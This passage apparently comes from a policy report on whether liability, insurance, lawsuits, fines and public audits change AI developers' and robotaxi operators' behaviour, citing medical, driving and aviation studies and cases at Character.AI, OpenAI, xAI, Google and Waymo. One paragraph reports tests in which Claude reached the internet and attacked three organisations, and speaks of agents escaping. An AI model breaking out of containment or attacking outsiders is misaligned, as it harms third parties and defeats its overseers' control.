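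Compulsory insurance would also help with developers that can't pay. The developer with $3 million would have to find an insurer willing to cover the full $10 million before it could release its model. Weil wants the required cover to increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of his talk by Harvard College (2026).

Insurers can't cover everything. If 1,000 businesses each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If all of them use the same AI model, it might receive none for years and then 1,000 at once. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would impose strict liability only where someone can reduce the remaining risk and someone can insure it. He excludes AI financial advice because a market crash hurts many clients at once. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI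 Liability*, also favour different rules for different uses of AI, and think the availability of insurance should influence how much liability the law imposes.

American nuclear law deals with uninsurable accidents by capping the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. This helps victims get paid quickly, but operators have no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. Weil opposes a similar cap for AI because he sees liability mainly as a way to prevent catastrophes.

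Evidence from driving shows that insurance can make people less careful. *On the Road Again* examined American states from 1982 to 2006 and found that traffic deaths were higher where states had raised the minimum cover that drivers must buy. Insurance could also make an AI developer less careful if the premium didn't depend on the developer's behaviour.

### What happened when liability changed

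Medicine has the most evidence on whether the threat of lawsuits makes people more careful, and much of it is discouraging. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of doctors and hospitals. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with the risk of being sued, and the other five found only limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link. Of 12 studies of other measures, such as patient satisfaction and safety, five found a link in some of their analyses.

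An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), warned that combining subtle legal changes with measures such as insurance premiums may have obscured real effects. It also pointed out that doctors often don't know the law, and a reform can't change the behaviour of doctors who are unaware of it.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals increased in five states that limited damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, compared with states that had no such limits. An early version of the paper put the increase at 10% to 15%, according to a review by the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom on Jotwell. Deaths did not noticeably increase, which may explain why studies of mortality often find no effect. The researchers concede that something else may have changed in those five states.

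Engstrom found the result surprising because negligent doctors pay so little of the cost of their mistakes. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims brings no payment. Insurance covers most of the payments that are made, and a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on past claims. Even if every lawsuit succeeded and doctors paid the damages themselves, a 2% chance of being sued means damages would have to be 50 times the harm for doctors to bear its full expected cost.

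The standard the law sets for doctors may matter more than how much they have to pay. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) criticise researchers for studying legal "pressure" without asking "pressure to do what?" They found that limits on damages had little effect on the quality of care. But some states had switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national standards. Care improved considerably where this raised the standard and did not get worse where it lowered it. In the version published in 2016, Frakes and Jena claim only that care "may improve".

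A few companies largely set the AI industry's customs. If courts accept those customs, as Choi's proposal might encourage them to do, the threat of larger damages may not lead to better safeguards. But courts can demand more than common practice. In 1932, as Kierans and colleagues recall, an American court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not providing a working radio, although most tugboats didn't have one. With a clear requirement to test a model for specific dangers, developers would also know what to do before anyone got hurt.

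The evidence from driving is mixed. Under no-fault laws, a driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash, and the right to sue is limited. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) estimates from American data for 1970 to 1998 that this reduction in liability raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Engstrom reports that some studies of New Zealand and Quebec also found more deaths, while other American studies found no effect.

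The 1994 law on small aircraft shows that the people who use a product also respond to liability. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared planes before and after they reached the age of 18, when owners and pilots could no longer sue the manufacturer. The end of this liability was associated with a 13.6% lower probability of an accident. Tabarrok explains in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that the manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so the change must have come from the people flying them. Most of it came from modest changes in how much they flew and what kind of flying they did.

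The same could happen with AI. A company that knew the developer would pay for any mistake might give an agent more permissions than it should. But the study doesn't show that ending developers' liability would make AI safer. The makers of old planes could do little to improve them, while a developer can change a model already in use. The study also doesn't address bystanders, who can't protect themselves by using the product less.

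AI developers may respond more strongly to liability than doctors or drivers do, because they have lawyers who follow the law closely and a single correction can protect millions of users. But the studies of medicine, driving and aviation all measured injuries that happen regularly, so they offer little guidance on whether a company would pay to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Ball thinks managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme risks.

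## What have lawsuits, fines and public audits changed in deployed AI products?

AI companies have often changed a product within days of a lawsuit, a regulator's order or an embarrassing test. Showing that the pressure caused the change is harder, because bad publicity, business interests and existing plans may also have contributed. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing companies under pressure with similar companies that nobody had singled out. A 2019 study of face-analysis software came close to doing that.

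### The companies that auditors named

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classify faces in photographs as male or female. The test used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and the paper named the companies.

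Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage of darker-skinned women whom each program misclassified.

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4 |
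| Kairos | No | – | 22.5 |

The audit probably caused much of the improvement. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not name, had error rates in 2018 about as high as those of the named companies in that audit. If the improvement had come from better methods spreading through the industry, Amazon and Kairos should have benefited too, and Amazon could afford the work as easily as Microsoft.

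The comparison has two weaknesses. The first audit did not test Amazon and Kairos, so they might also have improved, from a worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so some of their gains might not have carried over to other pictures. Publicity did not work on every company. Amazon disputed the 2019 findings and did not suspend police use of its software until June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

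In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) in effect ran the first half of a similar experiment on chatbots. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they posed as users of different ages in 1,050 trials with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. Some messages stated an age or school year, and others only hinted at one, for example with a misspelt question about a cartoon. When asked to estimate the user's age, the chatbots were right 93% to 99% of the time after an explicit statement. With hints alone, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on.

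Four of the five companies barred children under 13 in their policies, and Google let them use Gemini only through accounts their parents supervised. None of the chatbots blocked a user who appeared to be a child. Under American privacy law, a general-purpose service needs parents' consent to collect a child's data only if it has "actual knowledge" of the child's age. As with safety testing, a company can therefore be better off not finding out a user's age, which helps to explain why it might prefer not to block such users.

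Repeating the trials would show whether the five companies have started to act on what their chatbots can detect. The second round would also need to include some chatbots that the first left out, to separate the effect of publicity from changes across the industry.

### Character.AI shuts out minors

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that on the day she filed, the company introduced changes to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots. The company must have started work on these changes earlier, because they would take more than a day to design and test. It may have known that the suit was coming, or it may have had the changes ready and chosen that day to announce them. In December,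 days after two Texas families sued, Character.AI announced a separate model for users under 18, with filters on what they could send and receive.

A year later the company made a much bigger change. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then it would limit them to two hours a day at first, and then less. It also promised a new age-checking system. Minors made up about 10% of its 20 million users (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so the company was giving up the main use of its product for roughly two million people. Commercial interest is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless managers thought the company would lose more through lawsuits and damage to its reputation if it kept those users.

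Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators. Futurism noted that the company's announcement didn't mention the lawsuits. This proves little, because a company defending itself against negligence claims has good reason not to present a safety measure as a response to them. The news reports were also largely about the families who had sued, so the lawsuits may have influenced the decision through the publicity they generated.

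Character.AI also faced pressure from lawmakers and regulators. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from it and six other companies about chatbots and children. In mid-October, California passed a law on companion chatbots, and the day before Character.AI announced its own ban, two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Because all this happened within two months, nobody can isolate the effect of the lawsuits, but the case that outside pressure as a whole caused the company's ban is strong.

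The settlement can't have caused the change, because it came afterwards. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. The terms weren't public. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). So no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death, and other companies learned little about what the law requires of them.

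The ban restricts children's access but leaves the model unchanged for adults, so its effect depends on whether the company can tell who is a child. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the ban but that the announcement raised questions about how the company would check ages.

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent formal questions to Character.AI and three smaller companion services, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. None had meaningful age checks at the time, and they relied mainly on users to state their own age. By the time eSafety reported the answers, Character.AI had introduced age checks for Australian users and removed chat from its under-18 version. Chub AI had withdrawn from Australia, Chai had put its chats behind a subscription, and Nomi had promised better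 age checks.

The companies' responses to the same questions ranged from a promise to a withdrawal from Australia. Character.AI had announced its ban worldwide, so eSafety can claim only part of the credit for it. Chub AI's withdrawal is better evidence of what a national regulator can do, because the company left only Australia. Australia's new chatbot rules give a small company another reason to leave, since defying an order to comply can bring a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. However, eSafety's report summarises what the companies told the regulator and doesn't measure how many Australian children still get past the restrictions.

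Meta wasn't a defendant in the Character.AI suits, but in January 2026 it also paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in all its apps worldwide (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). It said it was developing a version for teens that would stick to topics such as education, sport and hobbies. The pause could be general deterrence, with Meta learning from another company's lawsuits, but politicians and the press were also criticising Meta itself.

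### ChatGPT and people in distress

OpenAI began changing how ChatGPT treats distressed users before the best-known lawsuit against it was filed. In early August 2025, the company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and started showing users reminders to take a break during long sessions.

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The post acknowledged that safeguards could weaken over a long conversation, so that ChatGPT might refer a user to a crisis hotline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. It also promised parental controls. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important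 to do so now.

That is unusually direct evidence that user deaths, and probably the publicity around them, changed the timing of an announcement, but weaker evidence that they changed the product. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described the work as already under way and promised parental controls within a month. The controls arrived in September and let parents link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive a notification if the system detected acute distress. OpenAI also said it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen.

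On 3 October OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version of GPT-5 retrained for sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports an estimate of how often answers in real use fell short of the company's guidelines, the results of automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind, and clinicians' judgements of a further set.

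| Type of conversation | Fall in bad answers in real use | Failures in automated tests, before and after | Fall in bad answers as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 73% to 8% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 80% | 50% to 3% | 42% |

Clinicians saw the smallest improvement, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already reported to be worse than the first GPT-5 in mental health emergencies. The other two measurements compared it with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians may have seen less improvement because they also used their own judgement, whereas OpenAI taught and scored the model with the same detailed guidelines. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. All three measurements showed an improvement, so it is probably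 real, though its size is uncertain.

These failures matter even if they are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. At the same rate, about 1.35 million people would have such conversations each week.

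OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a change meant to address warning signs spread over several chats. A separate model now writes short factual notes about serious risks in earlier conversations, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time. The notes add to the text that ChatGPT reads, and OpenAI also trained it to use them. In the company's tests with several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% where the user might harm others. But OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so the share of responses that remained unsafe is unclear. Rises from 40% to 56% and from 70% to 97% are both improvements of about 39%, but the first would leave 44% of responses unsafe and the second 3%.

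Companies can have commercial reasons to add a safeguard, as ChatGPT's age prediction shows. In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate which accounts belonged to minors and to apply extra protections to them. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) noted that the company was then preparing to allow adult content. OpenAI would have needed a way to keep minors away from that content even if nobody had sued. Adults whom the system mistook for minors could regain full access by submitting a selfie to an identity-checking company.

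By August OpenAI had built a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a ban on romantic language with teenagers, break reminders, and notifications to parents about signs of eating disorders. It also advertises homework help and quizzes, so the product may attract teenagers as well as protect them.

Customers sometimes put the opposite pressure on companies. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but users who missed the older model's warmth complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then GPT-4o was at the centre of several lawsuits, but so few people used it that the company lost little by withdrawing it.

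OpenAI says it improves its technology "independent of any litigation". The record suggests this is partly true. The company was working on the problem before August 2025, and the lawsuits probably brought some changes forward and made it disclose more about them. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. It expected them to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco that already combines many of the cases. New suits don't show that the safeguards failed, since they often concern events from months or years earlier.

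### Grok's image editor

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that xAI's Grok would edit photographs of real women and children to undress or sexualise them, and would post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

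On 9 January the company introduced its first major restriction, limiting image requests to Grok on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images but also made image generation a paid feature. Over the next few days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and California's attorney general announced another. On 14 January X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block the creation of such images where they were illegal.

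That last measure is the best evidence that the law mattered, because X matched it to the law in each place even though the bad publicity was worldwide. Malaysia and Indonesia also restored access only after the company promised them safeguards. Commercial interest can't easily explain the changes either, since the images drew attention to a product that xAI was trying to sell.

Soon after the restrictions began, nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot by uploading pictures of themselves and colleagues and asking for sexualised versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month, a difference small enough to be chance. Competing chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same kind of request.

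Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing such images in large numbers. The restrictions therefore worked much better in public posts, where outsiders could see the results, than in private chats. This is consistent with xAI having restricted a feature on X without changing what its image model would produce. Regulators who checked only the public posts would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

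### An order and a fine in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used both an order and a fine against OpenAI, with very different results. At the end of March 2023 it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. By the time service resumed on 28 April, OpenAI had added an age question for Italian users, a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training, and a way for them to request deletion of false information about themselves. The company told the authority that correcting such information was technically impossible at the time.

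The order almost certainly caused these changes, because the Garante had listed what it wanted and OpenAI couldn't serve Italian users until it complied. But the changes affected sign-up pages and data requests more than the model's answers, and a child could get past the age question by lying.

In December 2024, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million for training on personal data without a proper legal basis, failing to report a data breach, and lacking adequate age checks. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was disproportionate and nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

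The Garante imposed the fine 20 months after the main product changes, so the fine can't have caused them. It might have encouraged other companies to be careful, but the annulment will have weakened that effect. An order doesn't guarantee an adequate fix either. The Garante also blocked the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023. When it fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million in April 2025, it found that the age checks Luka had added since the block were still flawed.

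### Blocking a name

Blocking a false statement with an output filter is much easier than correcting it in a model's weights. In November 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its replies with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI removed the block, saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. But users found that several other names had the same effect.

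Some of these names belonged to people who had complained. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue over ChatGPT's false statement that he had gone to prison for bribery he had actually exposed. Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had written about an invented accusation of sexual harassment against him. Guido Scorza, then a member of the Garante's board, had publicised the right to demand deletion. Given this overlap, individual complaints very likely caused the blocks, although OpenAI never explained each one.

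OpenAI's models could still output the names through the API, so the filter was part of ChatGPT and the weights could still produce the false stories. The filter also stopped ChatGPT from discussing other people with the same names, and a website could prevent ChatGPT from summarising a page by including one of the names in its text. For the person concerned, though, a crude filter may be better than a false accusation that reappears in one answer in ten.

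A chatbot sometimes stops repeating a false statement for reasons unrelated to any complaint. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. OpenAI had added search to make the product more useful, not in response to the complaint. noyb argued that the false information might still be present in the model.

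Defamation suits have given developers only a weak reason to make their models more accurate. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a court in the state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and because the journalist hadn't believed the claim. A developer could reasonably conclude that prominent warnings are a cheaper defence than more accurate answers.

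Political pressure worked faster. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google that Gemma, one of its open-weight models, had generated a false rape allegation against her. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it, and said it had never intended the model to answer factual questions from the public. The letter almost certainly caused the removal, but developers could still use Gemma through Google's API or run copies they had already downloaded, so the same false answer remained available.

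### What is pending in December 2026

Several cases could involve much larger sums. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Florida's attorney general wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, and the possible penalties run into billions of dollars. OpenAI was facing more than 20 other lawsuits at the time. In September a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

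Victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing separately. A survivor filed a federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In another case, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of a man killed in the attack has argued that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

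OpenAI's argument about knowledge could affect how closely companies monitor users. In August 2025, four months after the shooting, the company described a system that sends human reviewers conversations in which users plan to harm others. The reviewers can refer imminent threats to the police. A ruling that depended only on what OpenAI actually knew would give developers another reason not to monitor conversations.

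The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can investigate suspected breaches and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. In October it asked OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic about tests in which Claude reached the internet and attacked three organisations.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must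 remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. If it doesn't, the Commission may be unable to punish a developer for harm that an unreleased model does to outsiders.

Any fine would also come too late to explain some of the repairs, because OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing before any formal investigation began. A fine could still influence what other developers do before their own agents escape.

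The table sets out the completed changes and how likely it is that the pressure caused them.

| Product | Pressure | Change | Layer | Later measurement | Did the pressure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Audit naming three companies, 2018 | New versions by August 2018 | Weights | Errors on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points | Probably; companies not named did much worse |
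| Character.AI | Lawsuits from October 2024; regulators and lawmakers in 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Access | The company's own answers to eSafety | Very likely, but the lawsuits' share is unclear |
| ChatGPT, distress | Lawsuits and publicity from August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025; retrained model, October 2025 | Access, monitor and weights | OpenAI's estimate of 65% to 80% fewer bad answers | Probably affected the timing; work had already begun |
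| ChatGPT, age prediction | Lawsuits and concern about minors | January 2026 | Access | No independent test of the new system | Unclear; OpenAI also needed it for adult content |
| Grok images | Regulators, national blocks and publicity, January 2026 | Limits on editing photos of real people, January 2026 | Access and filters | Grok met 29 of 43 test requests in late January | Very likely, mainly for public posts |
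| ChatGPT, blocked names | Complaints and threats to sue | In place by November 2024 | Output filter | Names still worked through the API | Very likely |
| Gemma | Senator's letter, October 2025 | Removed from AI Studio within days | Access | Still available through the API | Almost certainly |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Order, March 2023 | Age question and data forms, April 2023 | Access and data handling | Garante still found fault with age checks in 2024 | Almost certainly |
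| ChatGPT in Italy | €15 million fine, December 2024 | Main changes came 20 months earlier | – | Court annulled the fine in March 2026 | No |

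## What happens when a driverless car breaks the law?

Driverless taxis are a better test than chatbots of whether penalties correct an AI system, because outsiders can count the violations. A camera can record whether a car stopped for a school bus, for example. Waymo, the Alphabet company with the largest American fleet, writes the software, owns the cars and can update all of them within days, so if a penalty leads to a repair that works, violations should fall soon afterwards.

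### A ticket with no driver to receive it

A traffic ticket gives a human driver several reasons to change. The same person who will be driving next time pays the fine, and in California a moving violation usually also adds a point to their record, which can raise their insurance premium. A driver who gets four points in a year can lose their licence.

A driverless car has no human driver to ticket. Until July 2026, California's rules on moving violations applied only to human drivers, so police could ticket an empty car for parking violations but not for how it drove. In September 2025, an officer in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not ticket it (AutoSpies, 2026). Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the operator, so police there can ticket Waymo.

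Fining the company doesn't necessarily change much either. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars in San Francisco received 589 parking tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first half of 2026 and early July. The fines clearly haven't ended the violations, though the increase doesn't show that the cars now park worse, because the fleet was growing quickly. The fines came to $957,008 over about 18 months, or about $1,700 a day. For a Bay Area fleet of 800 to 1,200 cars, that is between $1.40 and $2.10 per car per day, which a taxi company could easily treat as the price of stopping where passengers want to get out.

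### California's notices to manufacturers

California closed the gap for moving violations with Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, and regulations that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026. Since 1 July, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer.

The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure when a police officer issues a notice of noncompliance for a driverless car. The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leave it where the car keeps its registration papers or hand it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company's address. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72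 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the car was putting people at risk and marked the notice for priority review. A company that misses the deadline can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

The DMV's instructions set no fine for the traffic violation itself. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported that critics complained the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice. Phil Ting, who wrote the law, expected the DMV to use the accumulated data to track safety and adjust permits. A notice is therefore closer to an incident report than a ticket. The engineers and the regulator receive the officer's observation within days, and any penalty comes later, through the company's permit.

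The California DMV can then limit a fleet's size, where and how fast it drives, and in what weather, without taking the whole service off the road, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California has since added a direct penalty for one offence. The state will fine companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026).

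It is too early to say whether the notices improve driving. The California DMV doesn't appear to have published how many have been issued since July, although it proposed that companies include them in their regular data reports.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

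Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car to clear the road. In these cases, the feature overrode the rule that protects children getting on and off the bus.

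Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. On 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation because a Waymo in Atlanta had driven around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. On 30 October Waymo decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The investigation may have hurried the company, but its engineers were also looking into a rise in these incidents in their own data.

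Waymo filed a formal recall on 10 December. By then every car had the new software, so the recall put the repair on the public record but did not change how the cars drove.

Austin's school district has the best public count of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses. Nobody there knew about the problem until the Atlanta incident led the district to check footage from its buses' stop-arm cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had not reported any violations. The figures below combine the district's letter in NHTSA's file with a later total from School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

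| Period | State of the fix | Violations in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| August to 5 November 2025 | Not yet installed | 14 |
| 5 November to about 20 November | Waymo installing it | 5 |
| About 20 November to mid-January 2026 | On every affected car | 5 |

Some of the five violations in the middle period may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the fix. That is less likely to explain the five in the last period. Schools were closed for about three of that period's eight weeks, so the rate was roughly one violation per school week, compared with 1.3 before the fix. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

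The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and said the fix had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped buses.

One of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils in Austin. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. Nobody was hit.

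Waymo's comparison with human drivers is therefore plausible, at least on that street. But the August fault can't explain this violation, because the software did stop the car, and a person Waymo had added as a safeguard made the mistake. To correct it, Waymo would have to change what remote staff can see, how it trains them, or whether their answer can override a stop arm that the car's sensors have detected.

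Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added that case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

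NHTSA has more power, and in November 2026 it opened a "recall query" into whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency is examining 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the company said the fix was complete. NHTSA will also assess what caused those later incidents. It could demand a new or wider recall, but the query isn't a finding against Waymo.

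The November 2025 update did not stop the violations, and most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The update may still have made violations rarer, because the fault had existed for only about two months before the fix and the period afterwards is much longer. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after, most would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 3. The real numbers aren't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA marked the total as confidential.

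Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). If so, its later changes probably worked better than the first, because the original fault brought 12 citations in seven weeks in autumn 2025, and by November 2026 schools had been back for about three months. But citations are an incomplete measure, since they depend on somebody checking the cameras, and Waymo's first known violation didn't lead to one.

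The tickets can hardly have motivated these repairs. At $300 each, tickets for all of Austin's first 19 violations would have cost the company $5,700. The federal investigations, the publicity and the risk of losing permission to operate were much more serious threats.

### Taking cars off the road

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV used its power over permits to ban Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV referred to "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action, as quoted in Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"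 warning* (2026). Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt on Route 101, and it suspended freeway driving in its other markets too.

Waymo had already tried to correct this fault. In a recall earlier in 2026, it told NHTSA that 3,871 of its driving systems might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep going at speed. It restricted freeway driving while it worked on an update. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the November halt as the company's second in California that year. Both halts prevented new freeway incidents while the cars stayed off freeways, but the cars would still need to recognise a closed road when they returned.

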